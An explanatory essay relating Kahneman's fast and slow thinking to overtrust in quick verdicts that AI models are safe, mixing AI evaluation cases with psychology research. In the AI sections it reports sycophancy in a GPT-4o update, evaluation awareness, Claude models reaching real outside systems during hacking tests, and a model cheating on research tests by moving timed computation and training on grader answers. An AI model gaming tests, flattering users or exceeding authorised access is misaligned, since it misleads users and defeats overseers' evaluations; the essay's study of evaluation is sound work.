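# Kahneman's two systems and overtrust in quick judgements that an AI model is safe

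## What people judge when they call a model safe

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called fast, automatic mental operations System 1 and slow, deliberate ones System 2. He argued that a fast judgement often feels certain even when it is wrong. People who evaluate artificial intelligence (AI) also form fast judgements about whether a new model is safe, and companies and governments act on their verdicts. Evaluators overtrust a fast judgement when they rely on it more than its accuracy warrants. How common this is depends partly on psychology and partly on what they are judging, which is rather unusual.

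### Models, evaluators and evidence

A language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, after training on an enormous body of existing text. That training only makes it good at continuing a passage, so developers train it further to behave like an assistant. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, starts this stage with examples of ideal responses, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It then has the model answer prompts, rates the answers with several "reward signals" (whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether users like it) and adjusts the model to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Many current models also act as agents, running software and carrying out long tasks with little supervision.

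Alignment is the match between what a model tends to do and what its developers and users intend. A misaligned model might deceive its users or take actions that nobody authorised. A well-aligned model can still be dangerous if someone misuses it, so a safety evaluation is any test or review meant to show whether a model will behave dangerously or could help someone do harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the company's tests of the model, rates it the best-aligned model Anthropic had trained, by nearly every available measure. Anthropic still kept it from general release, largely because it was so good at hacking.

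Developers' own staff run most of these evaluations. Outside groups such as the nonprofit METR and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also test models before release, with varying access. When METR (2026) assessed whether Claude Mythos 5.2 could automate AI research, it used the kind of connection that customers' software uses, plus some information from Anthropic. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate the research, but was uncertain.

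Evidence about a model's safety includes benchmarks, red teaming and uplift studies. A benchmark scores a model on a fixed set of questions, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that developers can train a model specifically to do well on it. In red teaming, testers try to get past a model's safeguards or provoke bad behaviour. An uplift study compares how well people do a task with the model and without it. CSET notes that the results of red teaming and uplift studies depend on the people taking part, and even on a tester's mood that day.

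Evaluators also read transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did. Some transcripts include a reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. A trace can reveal a plan that the final answer leaves out. With Mythos Preview, however, Anthropic said it had found oversights late in the process that risked making it overestimate how reliable this kind of monitoring is. Interpretability researchers instead examine the numerical activity inside a model and try to work out which concepts it represents.

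### Why the verdict goes beyond the tests

All of this describes what a model has already done, but calling it "safe" is a claim about what it will do next, with new users and in situations nobody has tried. Even the measurements are usually indirect. To assess whether a model would help someone carry out a biological attack, evaluators measure something related, such as whether it cuts the time it takes to draw up a plan. Somebody then has to judge how well that result reflects the danger.

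Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which argues that the company's models pose little risk of catastrophe, shows how much of a safety case cannot be observed directly. It treats known and unknown misalignment as separate problems. Its claim that severe, pervasive misalignment has not gone unnoticed rests partly on the company's experience with earlier models. This is reasonable evidence, but it requires an inference from old models to new ones, and Anthropic lists the possibility that capabilities change suddenly as models grow among the report's limitations.

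Another limitation on that list is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be facing a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum writer cheema (2026) distinguishes recognition that the model states in its output or reasoning from recognition that appears only in its internal activity. Either kind makes a good result harder to interpret. A model that declines to steal a password during a test may be honest, or it may have recognised the test and declined for that reason. Awareness does little harm if the model would behave the same way without it, so cheema wants Anthropic to report how much awareness changes behaviour as well as how often it occurs. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that some models can tell evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour to match.

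Evaluators can also be wrong about the conditions of tests they have already run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during hacking tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had given the model access to the open internet.

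### From test results to a release

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update combined several changes that, by OpenAI's account, had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI then put the new version through its usual checks. Staff ran it on fixed test sets covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and on safety evaluations that mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what the company informally called "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and looking at their ratings, preferences and patterns of use.

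The fixed tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, the tendency to please and agree with the user at the expense of honesty or good advice. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although people there had discussed the risk for some time. The company gave the good results more weight than its testers' vague unease.

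OpenAI finished rolling out the new version on Friday 25 April, a launch it later described as "the wrong call". The model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

The experts were right that something was wrong, and the A/B figures were misleading, which is awkward for the view that more measurement is the cure for bad impressions. But the figures were themselves partly based on impressions. A thumbs-up is often a quick judgement by someone who enjoyed an answer, and even thousands of them are not evidence that the answers were good for the users. OpenAI was weighing many users' quick reactions, presented as statistics, against the reactions of a few experts.

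The episode also doesn't show that vibe checks are reliable. It came to light because the launch failed. To know how well a tester's unease predicts problems, one would also need to count the launches where a tester felt uneasy and nothing went wrong. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that hands-on testing should count for more, and committed to blocking launches on qualitative signals even when the A/B results look good. Whether that is wise depends on how accurate those testers' impressions usually are.

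### Where an impression can enter

The first step is to choose the tests. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so no test score could have revealed the problem. People choose tests by imagining what might go wrong, so they don't test for dangers that don't come to mind. CSET's survey of red-teaming tools compares this to a bank that hires people to break into its own vault. If the bank is worried about burglars, it gives the testers lockpicks and rope. Even if the vault holds, the bank learns nothing about whether a smooth talker could persuade an employee to open it. CSET calls the result a "false sense of security", and the bank's managers would presumably feel as reassured as if they had tested for the right threat.

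Someone then has to read the transcripts, or decide who or what will. To find more cases like its four hacking incidents, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. People can read only a small fraction of that many, so they have to judge a model from a sample and decide when the sample is big enough. It also matters who is reading. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that during biological and chemical red teaming, the model offered optimistic plans and dismissed practical obstacles until someone challenged it. Testers who knew how to challenge it tended to catch the errors, while the others tended to carry them forward.

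When a result is odd, it is easy to accept an explanation because it feels right. In April 2026 Anthropic asked 18 staff members about Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would drop if it talked the answers through with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model. That suspicion may well have been correct, but it made a somewhat alarming result less alarming, and Anthropic did not hold the conversations that would have tested it this time.

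Hunches can also be less reassuring than test results. In September, Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below the older Claude Opus 5 on an internal test of diagnosing real engineering problems. Anthropic's staff had a "qualitative sense" that the new model was somewhat more useful for such work, so they suggested that the low score might be an artefact of the test. Sometimes people do check, as when Anthropic reviewed by hand every top-scoring attempt by Mythos Preview on a set of automated research tests and threw out attempts with problems such as cheating. In one test, the model had moved the real computation outside the timed section. In another, it had found the grader's answers and trained on them.

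The last step is summing up the evidence, where test scores have come to matter less. Mythos Preview did so well on many of Anthropic's most objective tests that they could no longer show it to be below the danger thresholds. The remaining evidence, which was trends across models and reports from staff who used it, was harder to score. Anthropic acknowledged that its verdicts on capability increasingly rest on subjective judgement. Its conclusion that the model was not close to replacing its researchers was a "qualitative judgment" by the officer responsible for its catastrophic-risk policy, who drew on conversations with employees and observation of their work. The company considered this judgement well informed but found its basis hard to set out. Five months later, the "most significant factor" in the same verdict on Mythos 5.1 was again the staff's day-to-day use.

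The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) described the process more bluntly in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*: "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." He added that this usually produces good decisions, though he disputed Anthropic's latest verdict on automated research.

Qualitative judgements need not be quick. An officer who has watched colleagues use a model for weeks and gone through examples of its failures may have reasoned with great care. A quick judgement here is one that comes to mind without deliberate reasoning and that the person accepts with little or no checking. People can make one from a number as easily as from a conversation.

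The final decision about a model's safety is rarely a simple yes or no. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Evaluators therefore have to judge the safeguards and the users as well as the model.

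### What confidence would have to tell us

An evaluator may feel more or less sure at each of these points. Is the verdict more likely to be right when the evaluator feels surer?

In an invented example, an evaluator gives verdicts on 40 models and feels sure about 20 of them. If 18 of the sure verdicts turn out to be correct but only 12 of the unsure ones do, feeling sure is a useful sign that a verdict is correct. If 15 of each turn out to be correct, the feeling is uninformative, however strong it is. Even in the first case, an evaluator who claimed 99% certainty about the sure verdicts would be overconfident, because only 90% of them were correct.

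Such a tally is hard to compile for AI safety. Users noticed GPT-4o's sycophancy within days because so many people were talking to it. But a judgement that the risk of catastrophe is low may not be contradicted for years, and an evaluator who was merely lucky would have the same record as one who was right.

An evaluator who reads a hundred courteous transcripts and concludes that the model has a good character may be overtrusting their own impression. If they instead give the transcripts to a model and accept its summary, they may be overtrusting the machine. This is called automation bias, and it is also among the concerns in CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. Anthropic's first search for its hacking incidents, an automated one covering about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set that included the fourth case. Someone who assumed that search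 was complete would have overtrusted the machine, even if they had no impression of the model's character. An evaluator can also be deeply suspicious of a model and still be far too sure that they can tell when it is lying.

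## System 1 and System 2, and the dispute over whether they exist

Kahneman won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, largely for experiments with Amos Tversky, who died in 1996, on the mistakes people make when they judge probabilities or choose between gambles. In *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (2003), a revised version of his prize lecture, Kahneman tried to explain those mistakes with a single account of how people think. His bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) brought it to a much larger audience. Psychologists still argue about the account, and its critics include people who helped develop it.

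### Two kinds of mental operation

Multiplying 17 by 258 is a System 2 operation. It is slow, deliberate and effortful, and is done one step at a time. Reluctance to eat chocolate shaped like a cockroach comes from System 1. It arises immediately, by association, and persists even when the person knows it is only chocolate. System 1 also runs on habit, which makes it hard to change, while System 2 is more flexible and can follow explicit rules.

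Kahneman thought effort was the most useful of these features for telling the two systems apart. People can only make so much mental effort at a time, so two effortful tasks interfere with each other, while an effortless one interferes little. Drivers, for example, stop chatting when traffic gets difficult. Psychologists test for effort by giving people a second demanding task, such as remembering several digits, and seeing what gets worse. People who are busy remembering digits check their thoughts less well and are much more likely to blurt out whatever comes to mind, so Kahneman counted this checking as System 2 work.

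Kahneman also distinguished impressions, which are involuntary and which the person may be unable to put into words, from judgements, which are explicit and intentional even if kept private. The OpenAI testers who felt that the new GPT-4o was slightly off had an impression. If they had turned it directly into a judgement of the model, Kahneman would have called that judgement intuitive. He held that System 2 takes part in every judgement, including intuitive ones, because the person has at least allowed the impression to become a judgement.

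Kahneman took the labels "System 1" and "System 2" from Keith Stanovich and Richard West (2000), who had meant them to be neutral. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) dates the labels to work Stanovich published in 1999 and the theory to the 1970s and 1980s, citing Wason and Evans (1975) among its origins. Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans had asked people which cards they would turn over to test a rule about letters and numbers. People tended to choose the cards that the rule mentioned, whether or not this was correct, and then gave plausible logical reasons for their choice. Wason and Evans suspected that a separate process had supplied the reasons afterwards. If so, a well-argued rationale for a verdict is weak evidence that the person reached the verdict by reasoning.

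### Why some thoughts come to mind

Much of Kahneman's explanation depends on accessibility, psychologists' term for the ease with which a thought comes to mind. Someone looking at a tower of blocks sees at once how tall it is, but has to work out how much floor the blocks would cover side by side. If the same blocks are spread over the floor, the area is obvious, but the height of the tower they could make has to be worked out. People shown a set of lines get an immediate impression of their average length, but not of their total length.

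Expectations also affect intuitive judgements. The same ambiguous scrawl looks like a letter in a row of letters and a number in a row of numbers, and someone who sees only one row doesn't notice the other reading. Kahneman thought intuitive judgement suppresses ambiguity in the same way. He held that doubt requires entertaining two incompatible thoughts about the same thing, which he assigned to System 2. An evaluator who expects a model to behave well might therefore read an ambiguous transcript as harmless without noticing that it could be read another way.

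Wording can change what comes easily to mind without changing any facts. In a problem by Tversky and Kahneman, a disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme will save 200 of them for certain, and another has a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and otherwise saves nobody. Most people choose the certain option. But when the first programme is described as one in which 400 people will die, most people prefer the gamble, although the numbers are the same. Kahneman argues that people passively accept the description they get and don't spontaneously translate "200 saved" into "400 dead".

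### Light checking and the bat-and-ball problem

Most thoughts that come easily to mind are good enough to act on. Kahneman claimed that people do check them, but loosely, so many wrong ones get through. He cites an experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues in which someone tried to cut in at a copying machine. People turned down a request that came with no reason, but accepted almost anything in the form of an explanation, including that the person wanted to make copies.

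His best-known example is a puzzle by the psychologist Shane Frederick. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, the bat is a dollar dearer than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. Almost everyone first thinks of ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is five cents, which makes the bat $1.05. Checking takes a few seconds, but 47 of 93 Princeton students (50%) and 164 of 293 University of Michigan students (56%) gave a wrong answer. The arithmetic can't have been too hard for many of them, and Kahneman concluded that they had answered without checking.

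People can know a rule and still fail to apply it because it doesn't come to mind. In one study, inexperienced traders bid an average of $4.05 for a small set of sports cards in good condition. The average bid for a larger set, which contained the same cards and some in poor condition, was $1.82. When traders saw both sets together, they bid $2.89 for the small one and $3.32 for the large one. Presumably all of them knew that extra cards can't make a set worth less, but they applied the rule only when they could compare the two sets.

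According to Kahneman, people are worse at catching such errors when they are under time pressure, doing a second task, working at the wrong time of day for their temperament, or in a good mood. Intelligence, a liking for thinking and some exposure to statistics all help. High stakes help less than one would hope, because although people try harder, some of the effort goes into defending a decision they have already made. Even people who notice an error tend to correct it too little and end up near their first impression.

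This is discouraging for safety evaluation, where the stakes are high, deadlines are often short, and the team may be in a good mood about its new model.

### What the two systems are not

System 1 and System 2 don't correspond neatly to emotion and reason. Kahneman described System 1 as often emotionally charged, and he thought people automatically assess whether things are good or bad. But his list of automatic assessments also includes size, distance, loudness and similarity, which usually involve little emotion. Effortful thinking can also serve an emotion, as when someone works hard to justify a choice they are attached to.

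The distinction between System 1 and System 2 also isn't the same as the one between unconscious and conscious thought. People are usually aware of an impression, even if they can't say where it came from. With the bat-and-ball puzzle, they often can. *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, by the cognitive scientist Nick Byrd, summarises a 2023 paper in which Andrew Meyer and Frederick reported 59 studies of the puzzle. Most people seem to reach ten cents by subtracting $1.00 from $1.10, and they often know that they did. Evans and Stanovich think both kinds of process have conscious and unconscious aspects, and that "conscious" is too vague to define either.

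System 1 makes mistakes, but it also produces accurate intuitions. One of Kahneman's examples is a chess master who sees a forced win while walking past the board.

Kahneman regarded the two systems as useful fictions, although his prose often reads as if they were real agents inside the head. In the 2011 book he calls them "fictitious characters" and says that neither has a home in any one part of the brain. He defended writing this way because readers find it easier to think about characters who do things than about lists of properties. The lecture is more careful. In it, saying that System 2 monitors System 1 is shorthand for a prediction about what happens when something disrupts effortful thought. For example, people who have to remember a list of words should make more mistakes with the bat and ball. Kahneman's account therefore depends on such predictions, and evidence that the brain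 does not contain two systems would do it little harm.

### Do the features go together?

A skilled typist types on purpose and can stop at will, which sounds like System 2, but hardly thinks about individual keys, which sounds like System 1. The Yale psychologists Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) argued that such mixtures are a general problem for sorting mental processes into two types, and they wanted psychologists to stop doing it. A process can be conscious, efficient, intentional or controllable, and in their view nobody had ever shown that these features correlate, and there were good reasons to think they don't.

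Pennycook and colleagues (2018), including Evans and Stanovich, replied that this criticism applied to an outdated theory. They argued that a two-process theory can rest on a single feature that separates the two processes, and that current theorists had already rejected the long lists of features.

Evans and Stanovich had cut the list down five years earlier. They defined a Type 1 process as autonomous, meaning it runs by itself once triggered, and as making no demands on working memory, the small store that holds whatever a person is currently thinking about. A Type 2 process needs working memory and lets people suppose something is true while keeping the supposition separate from what they believe. Speed, consciousness and the other features on the list typically accompany one type or the other but don't define it. Both men had also stopped writing about "System 1" and "System 2", because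 the names suggest exactly two systems, whereas System 1 covers many different processes.

Melnikoff and Bargh did not accept the reply. They quoted papers from 2013 to 2017 in which four of its five authors had described the two types with the familiar lists of adjectives. They added that a defining feature cannot predict anything if it correlates with nothing else, including speed, effort and error.

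This last point is correct, but it is compatible with Evans and Stanovich's view. They expect the features to correlate imperfectly, and an imperfect correlation still supports predictions. It does mean that the time an evaluation team spends on a verdict is weak evidence of how well it reasoned. Evans's list of common fallacies includes the beliefs that fast thinking must be Type 1 and that Type 2 thinking always gets the right answer.

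### Are correct answers corrected ones?

Kahneman's reading of the bat-and-ball problem assumes that ten cents comes to mind first, and that people who get the problem right then notice the error and correct it. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, calls the underlying assumption exclusivity, the idea that only deliberation, not intuition, can produce a certain kind of answer.

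In one of his examples, a small tray holds ten marbles, one of them red, and a large tray holds a hundred, nine of them red. People offered a prize for drawing a red marble often prefer the large tray, though it gives them a 9% chance of winning instead of 10%. On the traditional account, people are intuitively drawn to the larger number of red marbles and have to deliberate to compare the ratios. Some theories of moral judgement similarly assume that people have to deliberate to accept sacrificing one life to save five.

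There was evidence that people solve problems like the bat-and-ball problem by correcting a wrong first answer. People who get such problems right tend to take longer and to score higher on tests of cognitive ability. *Slower is not always better* (2017) found that correct answers to the bat-and-ball problem took longer than answers of ten cents. But a person who answers slowly and correctly may have started calculating straight away, without being tempted by the wrong answer.

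Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic?*, tested the sequence by asking for two answers to every problem. Participants first gave the answer that came to mind, as quickly as possible, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then saw the problem again, took as long as they liked to give a final answer, and rated their confidence again. In total, 419 people took part in four online experiments.

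Each person got eight base-rate problems and eight syllogisms. In a base-rate problem, people might read that a group contains 995 clowns and 5 accountants, see one member described with a single word, and judge whether that member was more likely to be a clown or an accountant. In a syllogism, they judged whether a conclusion followed from two premises, regardless of whether they believed it. For example, "Roses are flowers" is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises that all flowers need water and that roses need water. The tempting answer was wrong in half of the problems and correct in the other half.

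The obvious difficulty is that people may deliberate before their "first" answer. In the first experiment, Bago and De Neys relied on instructions alone. In the second they set a deadline of three seconds, about as long as another group had needed just to read the problem and click. The third had no deadline, but participants had to remember a pattern of four dots while giving their first answer. The fourth combined the deadline with the dots. Averaged over the experiments, the answers to the conflict problems fell into these patterns:

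| First answer, then final answer | Base-rate problems | Syllogisms |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% |
| Correct, then correct | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Wrong, then correct | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Correct, then wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |

The most common pattern was for people to give the tempting wrong answer and stay with it, as Kahneman would have predicted. But 74.8% of the correct final answers on the base-rate problems, and 87.6% of those on the syllogisms, had been correct from the start. The deadline and the dots did not make it any rarer for people to be right from the start.

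With only two options, some correct first answers must have been lucky guesses, but guessing and following the tempting answer can't together explain the results. If everyone did one or the other, guessers would be right half the time on both sorts of problem, and followers would be right whenever the tempting answer agreed with logic and wrong whenever it didn't. The success rates on the two sorts of problem would then add up to 100%. For first answers they add up to about 126% on the base-rate problems and 123% on the syllogisms, so at least some hurried answers reflected the base rates or the logic. This is less impressive on the base-rate problems, where it is enough to notice that 995 is more than 5.

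The bat-and-ball problem is harder, and Bago and De Neys (2019), in *The Smart System 1*, ran seven studies on it with a deadline and a memory task. They again concluded that many people who solve it don't need to correct themselves. Meyer and Frederick doubt that this is true of most correct answers. In Byrd's own studies, where people think aloud while they solve such puzzles, the share of correct but unreflective answers ranged from around 20% to 80%, with the higher rates for the bat and ball. Everyone seems to accept that people sometimes reach the correct answer this way, but they disagree about how often and by what route.

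Practice may be one way to improve intuitive answers. In *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*, the writer reports hating effortful thought but, after training their instincts on ratios and exponential growth, getting two of the three puzzles in Frederick's test right by instinct. They still get the bat and ball problem wrong that way. UQAM's *Debiased thinking, fast and slow* (2026), a talk announcement, mentions recent studies in which brief training improved people's intuitive reasoning.

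Deliberation helps, but less than the traditional account implies. De Neys cites a large study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020) in which hindering deliberation on a wide range of classic problems lowered accuracy from 62% to 52%. Accuracy fell, as Kahneman predicted, but most of the correct answers remained.

People can also keep a wrong answer after deliberating. Meyer and Frederick tested more than 72,000 people and tried many ways of making them think again about the bat-and-ball problem. Even when they told online participants that ten cents was wrong, nearly half stuck to it. Kahneman's picture of people who fail to check doesn't really cover these participants, who had good reason to check and still preferred their first answer.

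### What would start the checking?

De Neys's second objection is about logic more than data. If people rely on intuition by default and deliberate only when necessary, they need some way of knowing when it is necessary. The usual answer is that they start deliberating when their intuitive answer conflicts with their deliberate one. But they would have to deliberate first to have a deliberate answer, so this explanation is circular.

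He finds that none of the proposed repairs works. If a little low-effort deliberation is enough to detect the conflict by producing the better answer, then people can reach that answer without thinking hard. A third system that compares the other two would still need an answer from System 2 to compare. If both systems always run side by side, people spend effort deliberating even when they don't need to, and they can't trust the fast system's answer until the slow one has finished. The last proposal, that people never start deliberating of their own accord, can't explain those who do and get the answer right.

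Kahneman has a partial defence. On his account, a cue in the situation, such as seeing two sets of cards side by side, can prompt people to check their judgement even if they haven't already worked out the right answer. This doesn't explain why one Princeton student checks the price of the ball and another doesn't, when both have read the same problem.

Bago and De Neys sketch a different model, in which people have several competing intuitions of different strengths, including logical ones. A person could then start to deliberate because two intuitions are nearly equally strong, without needing to know in advance which is right. The model would also explain why people often seem to notice a conflict they don't resolve. De Neys reports that people who give the tempting wrong answer typically take longer and feel less confident than they do on a version without the conflict, though some studies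 have failed to find this.

### One process or two

If intuition can produce both kinds of answer, perhaps there is only one process. Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, asked 128 people to make 60 choices between two imaginary stocks, using forecasts from four experts whose past accuracy they could see. They told 67 participants to decide intuitively and as fast as possible, and the other 61 to take their time and reflect.

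Forst and Glöckner then compared several mathematical models of how people might combine the forecasts. Some were step-by-step rules, such as following the most accurate expert who favours one stock over the other, or counting the favourable forecasts. Another was a network in which forecasts and stocks simultaneously strengthen or weaken each other until one stock and the evidence for it are the strongest. The people told to reflect took longer, felt that they were deciding more consciously, and made better choices. But the network model fitted most people best in both groups, and Forst and Glöckner found no sign that reflection made people switch to step-by-step rules.

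So deliberation can improve decisions without being a separate kind of thinking, at least in a task like this one, where all the evidence was on the screen and participants only had to weigh it. Someone who solves the bat-and-ball problem by algebra is surely following steps, and only a different experiment could show that the same network can follow steps too.

*Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise* (2025) also questions the division. It draws on the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who distinguished intuition from analysis by their errors. He expected intuitive estimates to scatter around the truth, and analytical answers to be mostly exact with an occasional large miss. By that standard, ten cents is an odd example of intuition. In the 2017 response-time study, 259 answers to the puzzle were ten cents and only 15 were some other wrong number, which looks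 more like a mistaken calculation than a vague hunch.

*On Dual- and Single-Process Models of Thinking* (2021), also by De Neys, argues that no good evidence currently settles whether there is one process or two, and that psychologists don't need the answer. Both sides accept that people sometimes think quickly with little effort and sometimes slowly with more, and both can study what difference that makes. Güss and Powell (2026) still rank dual-process theory among the most influential in cognitive psychology.

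### What failed to replicate

Separately, some of the experiments in the 2011 book have failed to replicate. Its fourth chapter relies heavily on social priming, the idea that slight cues can change people's behaviour without their noticing. Kahneman told readers that "disbelief is not an option". In the most famous experiment, John Bargh, who later wanted to abandon the two types, and his colleagues had students rearrange words into sentences. Students given words related to old age then walked more slowly down the corridor.

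Doyen and colleagues (2012) repeated the experiment with more participants and automatic timing, and found no slowing. In a follow-up, the slowing appeared only when the experimenters expected it. Later that year Kahneman warned priming researchers in an open letter of a "train wreck looming" and urged them to replicate one another's results. In 2017 Schimmack, Heene and Kesavan published a statistical critique of the chapter on a blog. Kahneman replied there that he had "placed too much faith in underpowered studies", which have too few participants to detect their effects reliably, and that the evidence was much weaker than he had believed. He still believed that cues can prime actions.

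Kahneman was unusually well placed to avoid the mistake, because he and Tversky had published a paper in 1971 on researchers' exaggerated faith in small samples. The chapter is a convincing example of an expert who felt certain on poor evidence, but many of the findings it reports are less convincing.

Later research cast doubt on two other findings about System 2 in the book. One is ego depletion, the claim that self-control draws on a limited supply that can run out. Hagger and colleagues (2016) tested it in 23 laboratories with about 2,000 participants and found an effect close to zero. The other is that students made far fewer mistakes on the bat and ball and its two companion puzzles when the print was faint and hard to read, supposedly because the strain engaged System 2. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015) pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no benefit,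 which leaves little reason to expect that a hard-to-read typeface would make evaluators more careful.

Much of Kahneman's own work with Tversky has held up better. In the Many Labs project, Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated 13 well-known effects with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. The disease problem replicated, though with a smaller effect than in the original. Anchoring, in which an arbitrary number pulls people's estimates towards it, also replicated. The two effects that clearly failed to replicate were both forms of social priming. After 59 studies by Meyer and Frederick, the error in the bat-and-ball problem is probably among the most reliable in psychology.

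### What the worry about safety verdicts needs

An evaluator can overtrust a quick judgement regardless of whether people have two systems, two types of process or one network that sometimes runs for longer. This can happen even if first impressions are usually right, and Bago and De Neys's results are a good reason not to assume that they are usually wrong. But it happens only if the evaluator can't tell good impressions from bad ones. The most natural way to tell them apart is by how sure one feels, so the worry about overtrust depends on confidence being a poor guide to accuracy.

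In the two-answer experiments, participants rated their confidence in each answer. People who changed their minds had been less sure of their first answer than people who didn't, so low confidence was a useful warning. High confidence was much less informative, because people who gave the correct answer twice were very confident, but so were people who gave the wrong answer twice, even after taking as much time as they wanted.

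This is compatible with De Neys's finding that people are typically less confident when they give the intuitive but wrong answer to a conflict problem, because confidence can drop a little and still be high. Researchers can detect the drop because they also have the same people's confidence ratings on matching problems without a conflict, but an evaluator who has just read a transcript has nothing to compare their confidence with.

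## Why a mistaken impression can feel certain

As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman helped choose candidates for officer training. *Don't Blink! The Hazards of Confidence* (Kahneman, 2011) describes one of the tests. Eight strangers had to get themselves and a long log over a wall about six feet high. If the log touched the ground or the wall, or if anyone touched the wall, they had to start again. Kahneman and a colleague watched who took charge, who sulked and who gave up. After several such tests, the two psychologists graded each man's leadership, usually with little doubt.

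Every few months, Kahneman and his colleague learned how the candidates they had assessed had done at the officer school. Their forecasts had been better than blind guesses, "but not by much". Yet they felt almost as certain as ever about the next group. This reminded Kahneman of a visual illusion, which still looks real to someone who knows that it is false. He called this unjustified confidence in a judgement the illusion of validity. It comes from how well the evidence fits together.

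Kahneman was writing more than fifty years later, but he and Tversky had published similar data in 1973. *On the Psychology of Prediction* describes over 200 cases in which members of the army's selection board forecast a candidate's final grade at officer school. The board members knew that such forecasts correlated only about 0.2 to 0.4 with the real outcomes. Those correlations are better than "negligible", the word Kahneman used in 2011, but they call for cautious forecasts. If the correlation is 0.3, the best forecast for a man who looks two standard deviations above average (roughly the top 2%) is only 0.6 standard deviations above average (roughly the top 27%). The board members instead predicted the two highest grades exactly as often as candidates earned them, as though their forecasts were perfect. They also predicted fewer failures than there were.

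Kahneman argues that confidence is a feeling that depends mostly on how coherent a story is and how easily it comes to mind. A story can have both qualities even if there is little evidence for it. Several well-known errors of judgement arise this way, and each could affect a verdict on an AI model.

### Answering an easier question

Kahneman had to predict how a man would perform in training and combat, but he instead judged how the man had performed at the wall. He and Frederick later called this kind of error attribute substitution. Someone who has to judge one thing unknowingly judges a related thing that comes to mind more easily. In an example from Kahneman's lecture, a person who has to estimate how many long-distance relationships end within a year may instead judge how easily they can think of one that did.

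The strongest evidence comes from an experiment about a fictitious graduate student, Tom W., whom Kahneman and Tversky described as orderly, a rather dull writer and short of sympathy for other people. They asked 65 people how similar Tom was to the typical student in each of nine fields, and 69 others what share of graduate students each field had. A third group, 114 graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. Kahneman and Tversky told this group that a psychologist had based the description on projective tests, such as inkblot tests, when Tom was in high school. The students thought that predictions from such tests would be right only 23% of the time.

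Because the evidence was so poor, they should have relied mainly on the sizes of the fields. But their rankings correlated almost perfectly with the similarity rankings (0.97) and negatively with the sizes (−0.65). More than 95% of them thought Tom was more likely to be studying computer science than humanities or education, although the other group estimated that humanities and education had about three times as many students.

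These students surely knew that similarity and probability are different, but Kahneman argued that they didn't notice they had judged similarity instead of probability. Tom's similarity to a computer scientist is relevant to the question, and the judgement came to mind at once and with high confidence, so they had little reason to check it.

Suppose an evaluator reads thirty conversations to find out whether a model is safe, and finds it polite and clear. Judging whether a model is polite and clear is much easier than judging whether it is safe, and the evaluator could answer the easier question while believing they had answered the harder one. Politeness is especially poor evidence of safety because developers train models to be polite, so a dangerous model would probably be polite too.

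Evidence that fits a safe model and a dangerous one equally well should not change the evaluator's opinion. Another of Kahneman and Tversky's experiments suggests that it might. They told one group that a set of 100 men contained 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another group the reverse. When people judged a man they knew nothing about, they correctly gave a 30% or 70% chance that he was an engineer. They then judged Dick, who was described as 30, married, able, motivated and popular with his colleagues. The description has no bearing on whether Dick is an engineer, but it led people to ignore the proportions they had been given, and the median answer was 50% in both groups.

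### Ignoring what is missing

Kahneman summed up a broader habit as "What you see is all there is". People make the best story they can from the evidence before them and don't allow for what they haven't seen. At the wall, Kahneman had seen an hour of a man's behaviour in an artificial situation and almost nothing of what would matter later.

People might judge better if they knew that evidence was missing. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, tested this with 137 students and six court cases. Some students read the arguments of both sides. The rest read only background information, or the background and one side's arguments, and were reminded that the jurors had read both sides' arguments. All the students guessed how many of 20 jurors had voted for the plaintiff and gave a range they were 90% sure contained the real number.

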